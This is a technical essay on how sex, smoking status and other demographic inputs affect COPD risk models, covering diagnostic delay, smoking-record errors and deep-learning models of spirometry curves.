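*Sex-Based Disparities in Clinical Burden and Diagnostic Delay in COPD*, a study in primary care, found that women were more likely than men to be diagnosed late. At diagnosis, the women were younger and had smoked much less, but they had a lower FEV1 percent predicted, more breathlessness and more flare-ups. Percent predicted already allows for women's smaller lungs, so lung size does not explain the lower value. Either the women were diagnosed at a later stage, or their disease had progressed faster. The National Academies cite evidence that women with COPD may lose lung function faster than men.

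The women were also more likely to have a history of asthma, so some doctors may have treated their COPD as asthma for years. In *Prognostic models for mortality and hospitalisation risk*, which covers 8,578 Australians with COPD, 18% of the women had never smoked, compared with 9% of the men. A doctor who suspected COPD only in people who had smoked would miss about twice as large a share of the women as of the men.

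The evidence that women are less likely to be diagnosed is weaker. In the pooled analysis that GOLD cites, men with obstructed airways were more likely to have gone undiagnosed. Women could still wait longer for a diagnosis. Those with small lungs get breathless sooner, which gives them more reason to see a doctor, but the doctor may then take longer to think of COPD. Studies of diagnosed people can measure this delay but miss those who were never diagnosed.

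The fixed 0.70 cutoff may also contribute slightly in middle age, because the lower limit of normal drops below 0.70 about ten years earlier in men than in women. Between those ages, the cutoff flags some men whose ratio is normal for their age and misses some women whose ratio is abnormally low.

A model trained on recorded diagnoses would reflect any delay in diagnosis as well as the disease itself, so it could underestimate younger women's risk.

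### Predicting sex from lung tests

Lung tests contain a good deal of information about sex, so leaving sex out of a model may not remove its influence. Mayo Clinic researchers trained models to predict sex in 6,392 adults without lung disease (*Estimating a Physiological Lung Function Score and Biological Sex*, 2026). A model with basic spirometry and demographic inputs had an AUROC of 0.965. Adding lung volumes and gas transfer raised it to 0.981, and so did adding features of the breathing curve. Peak flow, height and age were among the most influential inputs. Removing height and weight from the fuller models made almost no difference, with AUROCs of 0.980 and 0.981. The researchers did not repeat this check with basic spirometry, so height may matter more there.

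The model with the curve features correctly classified 91.7% of the men and 95.6% of the women in a separate test set of 1,258 people. It misclassified about 44 of 528 men and 32 of 730 women.

A model that receives full lung tests could infer the sex of most healthy patients even if the sex field is deleted. If sex helps to predict the label, training will tend to make the model use it. Any bias that sex carries into the predictions could therefore survive the deletion.

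However, the AUROC would probably be lower than 0.981 for patients in a clinic. The team kept only people whose results were within the limits of normal, which differ between men and women. This removed men with unusually small lungs and women with unusually large ones, who are the hardest to classify. Disease would also make the sexes harder to tell apart, since a man with an average FEV1 who loses about a quarter of it has roughly the same FEV1 as the average woman.

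The study measures how much information about sex the tests contain, but a model trained to predict death might use very little of it. The study does not show that risk models in use infer sex, or that patients would be worse off if the models did.

Omitting sex could also cause harm. A man whose disease has shrunk his lungs may have volumes typical of a healthy woman, and a model without sex as an input could fail to distinguish the two. A model that includes sex can account for his volumes being low for a man.

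## Smoking status as an input

Reference equations adjust for age, sex and height because these affect lung function in healthy people. They deliberately leave out smoking because it damages the lungs, so a smoker's results are not compared with those of other smokers. Risk models usually include smoking status because they are designed to predict that damage.

Under GLI-2012, the 55-year-old man with an FEV1 of 2.2 litres is at 69% of predicted, with a z-score of −2.18. Suppose he smokes, and that smokers of his age and height have an FEV1 12% lower on average. An equation with a term for smoking would predict 2.80 litres instead of 3.18, which puts him at 79% of predicted with a z-score of −1.53. His result would then count as normal because he is being compared with other smokers, whose average FEV1 has also been lowered by smoking.

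Smoking status is useful in a risk model. *Prediction of COPD risk accounting for time-varying smoking exposures* reports that 14.1% of current smokers, 7.1% of former smokers and 2.9% of people who never smoked had COPD in the United States in 2011. Spirometry picks up only part of that difference. Two people of the same age, sex and height with the same low FEV1 should get the same z-score, even if one smokes and the other had severe pneumonia as a child. The smoker's health will still probably be worse over the next ten years, because further smoking will damage the lungs more and also causes heart disease and lung cancer.

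Unlike the other inputs, smoking is something a patient can stop, and the clinic usually relies on the patient to report it. Smoking also depends heavily on class and generation. *The prevalence of and factors associated with urinary cotinine-verified smoking* (Hong, Noh and Kim, 2018) used urine tests to identify smokers among 12,110 adults in South Korea. In that study, 55% of machine operators, assemblers and craft workers smoked, compared with 39% of managers and professionals. Among men, the share was 58% below the age of 45 and 35% from 65. A model trained on such a population would learn something about jobs and birth years from the smoking field, as well as the effect of smoke.

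A smoking coefficient estimated in one country may not suit another. *COPD in never-smokers* (Sönnerfors and Sköld, 2026) reports that smoking accounts for about 70% of COPD cases in high-income countries but only 30% to 40% in low- and middle-income countries, where more than 85% of the global burden falls.

### What each coding loses

A model can use smoking data only as recorded. Most records have a smoking category, and some have an amount, such as pack-years. One pack-year is about 7,300 cigarettes.

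| Coding | What it loses |
|---|---|
| Ever or never | The amount, and whether the person still smokes |
| Current, former or never | The amount, and how long ago a former smoker stopped |
| Pack-years | Whether the person smoked a little for decades or a lot for a few years, and when they stopped |
| Years smoked | The number of cigarettes a day, and when the person stopped |

Under the World Health Organization's definition, a never-smoker has smoked fewer than 100 cigarettes in their life. "Ever-smoker" therefore covers both someone who has smoked six packs in total and someone with 60 pack-years.

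Splitting "ever-smokers" into current and former smokers helps, but it can still rank people's risk in the wrong order. *Effect of smoking on the development of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* followed 6.3 million young people. Compared with non-smokers, the adjusted hazard ratio for COPD was 1.34 for current smokers with fewer than 15 pack-years, 1.49 for former smokers with 15 or more, and 2.02 for current smokers with 15 or more. A model given only smoking status would probably rank the first two groups the wrong way round.

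"Former" also covers people at very different stages of recovery. Rey-Brandariz, Pérez-Ríos and colleagues (2023), in *Tobacco Patterns and Risk of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, tested 8,819 Spaniards aged 40 and over, excluding people already diagnosed with COPD because the diagnosis might have changed how much they smoked. Former smokers who had stopped more than 15 years earlier had 1.2 times the odds of COPD compared with never-smokers (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5), and about a third of the odds of current smokers. Ordinary records include people with a diagnosis, so some of the former smokers in a model's training data will have stopped because they were already ill.

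Pack-years carry more information than smoking status. *Health effects associated with smoking* pools 15 studies and estimates the risk of COPD at 3.17 times a non-smoker's at 20 pack-years and 6.01 times at about 50, both with wide intervals. But 10 cigarettes a day for 40 years and 40 a day for 10 years both come to 20 pack-years, and there is no good reason to expect them to do the same damage. In the Spanish data, risk began to rise only after about 30 years of smoking.

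Researchers disagree about whether years of smoking or cigarettes per day matters more. Rey-Brandariz and colleagues lean towards cigarettes per day, but acknowledge that earlier studies of COPD found a greater influence of duration. They report an odds ratio of 10.1 for people smoking 40 or more cigarettes a day and 3.5 for people who had smoked for 50 years or more. These figures are not directly comparable because the model for years also included cigarettes per day, while the model for cigarettes per day did not include years. Cigarettes per day is zero for every never-smoker, so including it probably absorbed part of the effect of smoking itself.

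When the team combined the two measures, the gap mostly disappeared. Among people who had smoked for more than 40 years, the odds ratio was 3.4 for those who smoked 1 to 15 cigarettes a day and 4.8 for those who smoked 31 to 40. The interval around the 4.8, from 1.9 to 10.8, easily includes 3.4. This result seems closer to the earlier studies than to the team's interpretation.

The age at which someone started smoking may also matter. *Childhood Cigarette Smoking and Risk of COPD in Older U.S. Adults*, by Ozga, Sargent and colleagues, cites research that found more COPD among people who started before 15, regardless of their pack-years or years of smoking. Rey-Brandariz and colleagues, however, found no effect of starting age. If the records contain years smoked, cigarettes per day and years since quitting, a model can use all three as separate inputs instead of choosing between the measures,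 as the model in *Prediction of COPD risk accounting for time-varying smoking exposures* does.

### A pack-year threshold in lung cancer screening

How smoking history is coded affects who gets screened for lung cancer. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the starting age for screening from 55 to 50 and the required smoking history from 30 pack-years to 20. A 55-year-old woman who has smoked 10 cigarettes a day since she was 18 has 18.5 pack-years and does not qualify, while a man of the same age who has smoked 40 a day for 10 years has 20 pack-years and does.

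Among Americans who smoke, Black people tend to smoke fewer cigarettes a day than white people, so a pack-year rule excludes a larger share of Black smokers after the same number of years of smoking. A speaker quoted in AuntMinnie's *What causes lung cancers to be missed on screening?* said that the 2021 screening criteria still disadvantage younger Black patients, mainly because of the pack-year requirement. He also said that only half of all patients diagnosed with lung cancer would have met any of the earlier criteria.

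A rule based on 20 years of smoking would include the woman in the example. One point in its favour is that most studies, according to Rey-Brandariz and colleagues, found that smoking duration has the greatest influence on who develops lung cancer. But the rule would also include many light smokers at lower risk, which would lead to more scans and false alarms. Whether it treats Black and white smokers more equally and how many extra deaths it would prevent per scan are separate questions.

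### Who under-reports

Researchers can check self-reported smoking by measuring cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Cotinine has a half-life of about 20 hours, so a urine test detects smoking over the previous two or three days.

*A comparison of self-reported to cotinine-detected smoking status among adults in Georgia* (Williams, Rakovac and colleagues, 2020) checked survey answers from 1,901 adults in the country of Georgia against urine tests. Among people whose test indicated smoking, 83% of the men but only 39% of the women had said they smoked daily. The likely reason for the difference is stigma, which varies between countries. Williams and colleagues cite a survey of 4,530 Canadians in which men and women were about equally accurate.

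Women's reports of not smoking were nevertheless more reliable than men's. Of the 1,311 women who said they did not smoke, 100 (8%) tested positive, compared with 42 of 258 men (16%), because so many more men smoked. For a risk model, the share of reported non-smokers who actually smoke matters more than the share of smokers who admit it. As a rough illustration, suppose that COPD affects 14.1% of smokers and 2.9% of non-smokers, as in the American figures. If 16% of the men recorded as non-smokers actually smoke, about 4.7% of that group will have COPD. The model will then assign a 4.7% risk to the men who told the truth, whose actual risk is 2.9%. For women, the model's estimate would be about 3.8%.

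Hospital records have similar errors. Surace, Presneill and colleagues (2026) tested the urine of 481 patients in a Melbourne intensive care unit for cotinine (*Biochemical verification of tobacco use in ICU patients using point-of-care urinary cotinine*). The test was positive in 6% of recorded non-smokers and 17% of recorded former smokers, and negative in 17% of recorded current smokers. Staff did not have to fill in the smoking field, and status was unknown for 52 patients. Of those, 19% tested positive, so treating a blank as "non-smoker" would add errors.

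Patients with lung disease seem to under-report smoking most. In *Comparison between objective measures of smoking and self-reported smoking status*, all 104 patients with asthma or COPD said they were not current smokers, but cotinine tests indicated otherwise for 38% of them. In *High prevalence of falsely declaring nicotine abstinence in lung transplant candidates*, almost 15% of candidates tested positive for nicotine use, and about 85% of those who used nicotine had not reported it accurately. They had a strong reason to hide it because active smoking rules out a transplant. When smokers with COPD deny smoking more often than healthy smokers do, the training data contain too many ill "non-smokers", and the model underestimates the effect of smoking.

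Cotinine tests also react to nicotine patches and vaping, and heavy exposure to second-hand smoke can raise cotinine. In Vietnam's 2024 national survey, *Urinary cotinine concentration as a biomarker of environmental exposure to Nicotine* found that 9.9% of self-reported non-smokers were above the cut-off for smokers, and second-hand smoke may explain some of them. The test also misclassified 29.4% of the people who said they smoked. A more basic limit is that cotinine is gone within days, so the test can identify a current smoker but can't distinguish a former smoker from a never-smoker or confirm anyone's pack-years.

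### COPD in people who never smoked

Between 22% and 51% of people whose spirometry shows COPD have never smoked, according to the studies that Sönnerfors and Sköld review, and the worldwide share is about a third. Among the 858 Spaniards with previously undetected COPD, 31% had never smoked. In the cohort of 6.3 million young people, non-smokers had the lowest rate of COPD but accounted for 48% of the cases, because so many people in the cohort did not smoke.

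Causes of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in people who have never smoked include secondhand smoke, cooking smoke, workplace dust, outdoor pollution and poor lung growth in early life. *Risk factors for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in never‐smokers*, a systematic review, found that COPD was more strongly associated with earlier lung disease, such as asthma, tuberculosis and respiratory infections, than with exposures at work or in the environment. It also notes that more than 2.8 billion people cook with wood, dung or other biomass.

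A model that relies heavily on smoking can miss never-smokers with COPD. Suppose a spirometry curve looks obstructed enough to multiply the odds of COPD by 10. Starting from the American prevalence figures, a current smoker with this curve has a predicted risk of 62% and a never-smoker has one of 23%. If the clinic follows up anyone above 30%, it calls back only the smoker, although their curves are identical. In a population where 20% of people smoke and 25% used to, a model without the smoking input would give both of them a risk of about 40%.

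If COPD really is that much rarer in people like the never-smoker, her lower figure of 23% is the better estimate. But if doctors look for COPD mainly in smokers, and record every case in smokers but only half of those in never-smokers, the true prevalence in never-smokers would be 5.8% and her risk would be 38%, above the clinic's threshold. Checking the model's calibration against the same records would not reveal the problem, because 23% matches the recorded diagnoses.

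Even with perfect labels, the average risk among never-smokers is a poor estimate for a woman who has cooked over a wood fire for 30 years. Her smoke exposure could raise her predicted risk if the model had an input for it. Gadgil and colleagues' network, like most such models, uses smoking status but not cooking fuel, occupation or childhood illness. DeepSpiro, an earlier network for breathing curves, is less accurate in never-smokers than in smokers.

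COPD also tends to be milder in never-smokers, which is a reason to keep smoking status in models of future illness. In one international study that Sönnerfors and Sköld cite, 6% of never-smokers with COPD had severe or very severe obstruction, compared with 14% of those who had smoked. Never-smokers with COPD usually have less emphysema and lose lung function more slowly. It is unclear how well they respond to the usual treatments, because clinical trials have routinely excluded them.

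### What "adjusted for smoking" means

A risk model needs inputs that improve its predictions, whether or not they cause the outcome. Developers sometimes justify including smoking status by saying that the model "adjusts for" smoking as a confounder, meaning a common cause of an exposure and an outcome, which can make a harmless exposure look harmful. Such adjustment makes sense in a study that estimates the effect of a particular exposure, but a risk model has no such exposure. Gadgil and colleagues gave a more suitable reason, which is that a lung specialist on the team recognised smoking status as predictive of COPD.

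The difference matters when someone reads the model's other coefficients as effects. In a hypothetical town, 5% of never-smokers have COPD, as do 10% of people who have smoked for 20 years and 20% of people who have smoked for 40. The smokers in the town's factory have all smoked for 40 years, and those in its offices for 20. The factory dust is harmless. A model with the inputs "ever smoked" and "factory job" will still give the job a positive coefficient, because factory workers who smoke have twice the risk of office workers who smoke. Including the job improves the predictions because it helps to identify long-term smokers, but cleaning the factory's air would not prevent any cases.

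Recording years smoked would solve the problem in this invented town. In real data, some confounding always remains, because patients misremember or hide how much they smoked, and the people who smoke most also differ in income, housing and work. This confounding also affects the coefficients for sex and race, so including smoking status in a model does not show that the remaining differences between these groups are biological.

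Adding an input can even create a new association. *Characterisation of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in never-smokers and ever-smokers* (Sönnerfors, Jacobson and colleagues, 2026) compared 690 Swedes in five groups. Among people with normal lung function, 12% of both never-smokers and smokers reported asthma, so smoking and asthma seemed unrelated. Among people with COPD, 40% of never-smokers reported asthma, but only 13% of current smokers did. Airway obstruction must have some cause, so if smoking is not the cause, asthma becomes more likely. Part of the gap may also arise because people with asthma give up smoking, since 25% of ex-smokers with COPD reported asthma.

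A risk model that includes both spirometry and smoking status compares smokers with never-smokers who have the same lung function. Its smoking coefficient leaves out the harm that already shows in the spirometry, and it also reflects whatever else damaged the never-smokers' lungs. The coefficient can therefore be small or negative even in a population where smoking causes most of the disease.

A model's smoking-status input also does not show what a patient would gain by quitting. With the American prevalence figures, changing the entry from "current" to "former" on the day of the last cigarette halves the predicted risk, from 14.1% to 7.1%, although the lungs are the same as the day before. The Spanish estimate that long-term quitters have a third of the odds of current smokers is more informative, but it comes from a single survey that compares people who managed to quit with people who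 did not and leaves out anyone who died before the interview. Estimating the benefit of quitting requires studies that follow smokers over time and compare those who stop with similar people who continue, or trials that randomly assign smokers to get help with stopping.

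## How models of the full breathing curve use demographic inputs

FEV1 and FVC are two values read off a curve of hundreds of measurements. Since 2023 several teams have trained neural networks on the whole curve, hoping to find signs of disease that the two volumes miss. Most of these networks still take age, sex and smoking status, and some take height. These inputs are usually added after the network has reduced the curve to a short summary, so a published accuracy figure combines the contributions of the curve and the other inputs.

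### From one breath to one risk

Gadgil and colleagues used the first visits of 356,848 UK Biobank participants with a valid blow. The spirometer stored the exhaled volume every 10 milliseconds, so a six-second breath is a list of 600 numbers. Their software converts the volumes to litres and smooths them, replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. It then calculates flow by dividing the change in volume between samples by the time between them. If the volume rises from 2.000 to 2.030 litres in 10 milliseconds, the flow is 3 litres a second. The smoothing comes first because an error of 5 millilitres in one reading would change that flow by 0.5 litres a second.

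Plotting flow against volume gives the flow-volume curve. The software pads short curves with zeros to the length of the longest, cuts each curve into patches of 30 points and turns every patch into a list of 200 numbers. It adds a code for the patch's position to each list and puts one extra list, the summary token, at the front. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, updates each list using all the others, with attention weights setting how much each one contributes. After two layers, the summary token describes the whole curve, and a small additional network turns it into a first estimate of risk.

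The software adds the demographic inputs only at this stage, with age and height as whole numbers and sex and smoking status as binary values. It then passes everything to CatBoost, a program that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The trees produce the final risk.

It is less clear what the demographic inputs are combined with, because the paper's formula appends them to the first risk estimate, while its text describes adding them to the summary token. If the trees receive only the estimate and the demographic inputs, they can raise or lower the estimate for a short woman or a tall man, but they can't tell whether a curve scored badly because it was scooped or because it was small. They might be able to if they receive all 200 numbers in the summary token.

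Decision trees can't pass training signals back into a neural network, so the transformer has to train on the curve alone. It is therefore trained to use any feature of the curve associated with a COPD diagnosis, including features that mostly reflect age, sex or height. The Mayo Clinic models could identify most healthy people's sex from lung tests. The trees may therefore receive age and sex twice, directly from the form and less precisely from the curve.

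### Where other models add demographic inputs

*Inference of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with deep learning on raw spirograms* (2023), by Justin Cosentino and colleagues, introduced the network that most later work builds on. Its only input is the flow-volume curve. To find genes linked to COPD, the team treated the network's output as a continuous score of COPD risk and searched for genetic variants associated with it, as Behsaz and Carroll explain in *An ML-based approach to better characterize lung diseases* (2023).

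*Deep Learning for Detecting and Early Predicting Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepSpiro, which adds demographic inputs in a way that Gadgil and colleagues later copied. One network extracts features from patches of the curve, and a second processes the patches in sequence to estimate the probability of COPD. CatBoost then combines that probability with age, sex and smoking status, but not height, to produce a risk score. For people classed as free of COPD at this stage, another classifier uses the risk score and four measures of how scooped the curve is to estimate the chance of a diagnosis over the next one to five years. Age, sex and smoking status therefore affect this forecast through the risk score.

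In *SpiroLLM*, Mei, Long and colleagues (2026) give a language model a text prompt with the patient's age, sex, height and smoking status, the measured volumes, and the predicted values and z-scores from GLI-2012. A separate component converts the breathing curve into a form the language model can process, and the model writes a diagnostic report. Age, sex and height therefore enter both as text and through the z-scores.

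In *Deep Learning of Suboptimal Spirometry to Predict Respiratory Outcomes and Mortality*, Hill, Torop and colleagues (2025) left demographic inputs out of their main tests to test the curve by itself. They trained a network called Spiro-CLF on 940,705 blows, including failed ones, to recognise which blows came from the same person. Lung size is presumably one of the easiest ways to tell people apart, so the network's summary of a blow probably contains a good deal of information about height and sex.

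The breathing curve doesn't contain all the information that demographic inputs provide. Using failed and weaker blows, Spiro-CLF identified people with an FEV1/FVC ratio below 0.7 with an AUROC of 0.956. For an FEV1 below 80% of predicted, its AUROC was only 0.887, even with each person's best blow. The predicted value comes from a reference equation, and the model had none of that equation's demographic inputs.

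| Model | Demographic inputs | Where they enter |
|---|---|---|
| Cosentino's network | None | Nowhere |
| DeepSpiro | Age, sex, smoking status | After the network has reduced the curve to a probability |
| Gadgil's transformer | Age, sex, smoking status, height | After the network has summarised the curve |
| Spiro-CLF | None in the main tests | In a separate regression, for some comparisons |
| SpiroLLM | Age, sex, smoking status, height | In the prompt, and again through predicted values and z-scores |

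Developers may also add demographic inputs because their dataset is small. *Development of an Intelligent Clinical Decision Support System for Spirometry Quality Control* describes a network that judges whether a blow is good enough to use. The dataset had only 224 reports, and the developers added body mass index, age and sex partly to make up for the shortage. That seems a poor use of these inputs, because the rules for an acceptable blow are the same at 45 and 75, and a network that learns from a few dozen old patients with bad blows could mark down an old patient's good one.

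### The comparison that Gadgil and colleagues did not run

Gadgil and colleagues compared their transformer with DeepSpiro, the FEV1/FVC ratio and two small networks, one using only the four demographic inputs and the other using only the summary values FEV1, FVC and their ratio. Exacerbation here means a hospital admission with COPD as the main reason.

| AUROC | Developing COPD | Death from COPD | Exacerbation |
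|---|---|---|---|
| FEV1/FVC ratio | 0.759 | 0.863 | 0.805 |
| Demographic inputs alone | 0.743 | 0.817 | 0.801 |
| Summary values alone | 0.779 | 0.909 | 0.822 |
| DeepSpiro | 0.817 | 0.923 | 0.844 |
| Transformer | 0.828 | 0.929 | 0.851 |

The transformer beats the summary-value network by 0.049 for COPD, 0.020 for death and 0.029 for exacerbations. It also receives demographic inputs, which the summary-value network lacks. The paper attributes the gain to the richer signal in the raw curve, but it includes neither a summary-value network with demographic inputs nor a transformer without them, so how much the curve itself adds is unknown.

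The missing model would probably do well, because a network given FEV1, age, sex and height can calculate something close to percent predicted FEV1. The combination may therefore predict better than the results for FEV1 or the demographic inputs alone suggest. Some of the other differences between models are also small. Over five training runs, the transformer's AUROC for death had a standard deviation of 0.015, more than twice its lead over DeepSpiro.

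Two years later, Mei, Long and colleagues came close to running the missing comparison on a different UK Biobank sample. Three of their models are boosted trees with progressively more inputs.

| Inputs | AUROC for COPD |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, smoking status | 0.729 |
| The same, with height and body mass index | 0.737 |
| The same, with FEV1, FVC, their ratio and other summary values | 0.857 |
| Curve only, DeepSpiro's curve network | 0.825 |
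| Curve only, Cosentino's network | 0.836 |
| DeepSpiro: curve, age, sex, smoking status and FEV1/FVC ratio | 0.863 |
| Language model without the curve | 0.896 |
| Language model with the curve | 0.898 |

A model using demographic inputs and summary values scored higher than both curve-only networks and came within 0.006 of the full DeepSpiro model, with overlapping confidence intervals. DeepSpiro's curve network did slightly worse than Cosentino's until the team added the other inputs. This casts doubt on the 2024 DeepSpiro paper's claim that its design was better. That paper reported scores of 0.833 for DeepSpiro and 0.821 for Cosentino's network, but only DeepSpiro had age, sex and smoking status as inputs.

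Mei, Long and colleagues' language model reached 0.896 without the curve, so most of the rise from 0.857 to 0.898 must come from something else, perhaps the z-scores or the language model itself. They instead read the rise as evidence that the curve contains patterns missing from the numbers.

The curve did improve the model's final diagnoses, raising sensitivity from 77.6% to 81.7% with almost no change in specificity. In a test set of 1,843 people, that is about 33 more cases found and about three more false alarms. The version with the curve still scored 0.869 without the spirometry numbers in its prompt, so the curve and the numbers seem to carry largely the same information.

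The way the team built the sample limits all of these figures. They started with 10,748 people with COPD and an equal number without, then used a language model to remove anyone whose diagnosis contradicted their spirometry. That cut 23% of the cases and 5% of the controls. Removing these people will make any model that uses spirometry look better. The removed cases also included many of the patients for whom the curve might have added information to the numbers, so the comparison could understate the curve's value. The language model's AUROCs are based on a confidence score that a second language model assigned after reading each report.

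Hill and colleagues tested the curve more directly, but for other outcomes. They added Spiro-CLF's summary of the curve to regressions that already included spirometry summary values, demographics and other covariates. Asthma prediction improved by at least 9% over every baseline in UK Biobank and by about 2% in COPDGene, the American study of smokers. For death, they compared the curve only with other spirometry measures. In UK Biobank, the curve predicted death better than all the other measures combined, with a C statistic of 0.647 against 0.622, but no model in that test included age. If the curve reflects a person's age, it could do better in this comparison without adding any new information about the lungs.

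### Why the form had the best Brier score for death

Gadgil and colleagues also report Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. In the first section's example of ten hospital patients, the predictions have a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.21 for a model that assigns every patient a 30% risk.

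For death from COPD, the network with only demographic inputs had the best Brier score, 0.0011, compared with 0.0012 for the summary values, 0.0045 for the transformer and 0.0061 for DeepSpiro. This order is nearly the reverse of the one in the AUROC table. The demographic network also scored better than the summary values for developing COPD (0.0317 against 0.0335) and for exacerbations (0.0203 against 0.0209), though the transformer was best on both.

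The demographic network got its score by predicting low risks, as it should for so rare an outcome. Judging by the scores of the two small networks, only about 11 or 12 in every 10,000 participants died of COPD, so a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would also score about 0.0011. The demographic network's score therefore doesn't mean that age and smoking are better than a breathing test at identifying who will die.

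The transformer's score is more worrying than Gadgil and colleagues suggest. They note that it is still close to zero and take this as a sign of confidence, but almost any sensible model scores close to zero for an outcome this rare. A model would score 0.0045 if it gave 34 survivors in every 10,000 people a 100% risk of death and everyone else a risk of zero. The transformer's errors were surely spread more widely, but it must have given many people a risk that was far too high.

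One possible cause is the two-stage design, which DeepSpiro also uses. If the trees train on curve scores for the same people the transformer trained on, those scores will be more accurate than scores for new patients, and the trees will give them too much weight. Recalibrating the risks on separate data could correct this. A clinic that used the uncorrected risks would call in too many people.

### Where the labels come from

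In UK Biobank, a participant has COPD for the purposes of these models if the records mention it. Gadgil and colleagues and the DeepSpiro team both follow the procedure of Cosentino's group, which draws on three sources:

- **Self-report.** The participant names an illness, and the participant or a trained nurse finds its code.
- **Hospital records.** The team looks for the diagnostic codes for emphysema and COPD among inpatient records.
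- **Primary care.** The team translates family doctors' codes into the hospital scheme and looks for the same diagnoses.

A code from any one source is enough. The teams' lists differ slightly. DeepSpiro's includes the code for "other specified" COPD, which Gadgil and colleagues leave out. For deaths, they also count chronic bronchitis.

The labels don't use spirometry, so people with undiagnosed COPD count as healthy. Behsaz and Carroll call the labels noisy for that reason, and because people who use several health services have gaps in their records. No doctor reviewed the labels because expert review is slow and expensive, but their team argued that a model can still learn a useful score from unreliable labels. That works best when the errors are random rather than concentrated in one group.

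Most of the COPD labels seem to come from hospital records. Mei, Li and colleagues count 19,308 COPD cases among 348,039 people, and 16,254 of these cases appear in the hospital data. People who go into hospital for any reason have more chances to be given a COPD code, and older people go in more often. In these models, age may therefore partly predict contact with hospitals.

The choice of label also limits how high an AUROC can go. Bastidas-Goyes, Giraldo-Cadavid and colleagues (2026), in *Morphological Analysis of the Flow–Volume Curve for Identifying Fixed Airflow Obstruction*, reviewed 24 studies of the curve's shape. In one, the slope of the curve after its peak identified people with a ratio below 0.70 with an AUROC of 0.98. This does not show that the slope works better than a deep network that scores 0.83, because the slope and the ratio come from the same breath, while the network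 has to predict a label from medical records.

### Who volunteers for UK Biobank

UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69 at 21 centres across the UK. In the spirometry sample that Hill and colleagues used, the average age was 56, 56% were women and 95% were white. About 45% had ever smoked, and only 3.5% died during roughly 11 years of follow-up. Hill and colleagues warn of a "healthy volunteer" bias, since people who volunteer for research tend to be healthier than those who don't.

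The DeepSpiro and SpiroLLM teams narrowed the sample further, to people of European descent, because curves may differ between populations. Gadgil and colleagues report no such restriction, but if their sample resembled Hill's, about 1.3% were Black. A test set of one-tenth of the participants would then include about 460 Black people, of whom about 25 would have COPD at the 5.5% prevalence in DeepSpiro's data.

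Data cleaning also removes people. Gadgil and colleagues dropped blows with an FEV1, FVC or peak flow in the top or bottom 0.5% of all values, and the DeepSpiro and SpiroLLM teams used similar cut-offs. None of them describes adjusting these limits for sex or height, so the lower limits probably removed small, old women and very sick people of both sexes, and the upper limits probably removed tall young men. Hill and colleagues kept failed blows but required at least one good one from each person, and they note that old or severely ill patients are more likely to fail. The training data therefore underrepresent some of the patients who most need a diagnosis.

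Papers on new uses, such as *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Spirometry for Early Detection of Right Heart Failure* (2025), take their curves from the same volunteers. Spiro-CLF is unusual in having been tested on a separate cohort, COPDGene. Its C statistic for death there was 0.702, but its lead over the combined spirometry measures was no longer significant. Bastidas-Goyes and colleagues name external validation as one of the main gaps in the field.

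### Opposite reasons for including sex

Gadgil and colleagues include sex as an input because they say COPD is more common in women. Mei, Li and colleagues say it is more common in men, and cite a Chinese survey of 50,991 adults in which 11.9% of men and 5.4% of women had COPD. Both teams trained their models on UK Biobank data.

The worldwide review that GOLD cites agrees with the DeepSpiro paper. But neither a Chinese survey nor a worldwide average is a good guide to British volunteers, because the gap between men's and women's smoking varies widely between countries. The contradiction does not affect the finished models, because CatBoost learns the direction of the sex effect from the labels. DeepSpiro gives men higher risks than women. Gadgil's model uses nearly the same data and labels, so it quite likely does the same, contrary to its own justification.

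It shows that the input received little scrutiny. A better justification would compare how often men and women in UK Biobank are labelled with COPD, then examine how much of the gap reflects differences in disease and how much reflects differences in diagnosis.

### What the explanations reveal

Both papers include images meant to show how the model reaches its result. Gadgil and colleagues average the attention weights between the summary token and each patch, rescale them to add up to one, and colour the curve by these values. For predicting COPD in people with milder obstruction, the most important stretch came just after peak flow. In people with an FEV1 below 50% of predicted, it came later, when half to three-quarters of the air was out. The team's lung specialist found this consistent with medical knowledge.

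These maps can't show reliance on age, sex, height or smoking status, because those inputs enter after the transformer and have no attention weights. If the trees ignored the curve and used only age, the map would look the same. The maps also don't show what information the network takes from a highlighted patch. Peak flow was among the strongest clues to sex in the Mayo Clinic models, so a bright patch near the peak could reflect narrowed airways, a man's larger lungs, or both.

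DeepSpiro's paper includes a nomogram, a chart that gives points for each input and converts the total into a probability. Its inputs include the demographic variables, the probability predicted from the curve and the FEV1/FVC ratio. The chart comes from a separate logistic regression, not from the CatBoost model that makes DeepSpiro's predictions. Only a comparison of the model with and without the demographic inputs would show whether they improve accuracy. The team says the nomogram shows that they do, but it displays only the inputs' weights.

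The paper's SHAP analysis comes closer to measuring how much the model depends on demographics. SHAP splits the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction into a share for each input. Being male, being older and smoking all raised the predicted risk. But the probability calculated from the curve is a separate input, and its share includes any information about age or sex that the network picked up from the curve. The paper's plots show the predicted risk value rising with age and with the share of smokers. If that value is the curve's score, as it seems to be, SHAP understates how much the model depends on demographics.

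Researchers could measure the direct part by entering the same curve twice, once for a man of 55 and once for a woman of 55, and comparing the predicted risks. Neither paper reports doing this. To measure the indirect part, researchers could test how well the curve's summary predicts age, sex and smoking status, and then check whether the model is still accurate among people of the same age, sex and smoking history.

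## When a demographic input helps a group and when it harms it

A demographic input lets a model predict different risks for two groups. This helps if the groups' true risks differ, and it does harm if only their medical records differ. Both situations can produce the same training data, and in both the input improves the model's measured accuracy.

### Two worked examples

Suppose that 12% of 1,000 men and 8% of 1,000 women will develop a disease over the next few years, and that the records will show every case. Doctors start preventive treatment at a risk of 11%, where the expected benefit begins to outweigh the costs and side effects. A model whose only input is sex predicts 12% for the men and 8% for the women, so doctors treat the men. Without sex, the model predicts the average, 10%, for everyone, and doctors treat nobody. The 120 men who develop the disease therefore miss a treatment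 that was worth giving them.

Suppose the true risk is 10% in both sexes, but doctors record 80% of men's cases and only 50% of women's. A model that uses sex predicts 8% for men and 5% for women, while a model without it predicts 6.5% for everyone. All of these estimates are too low. A clinic that offers spirometry to anyone with a predicted risk above 6% would offer it only to men using the first model, and to everyone using the second.

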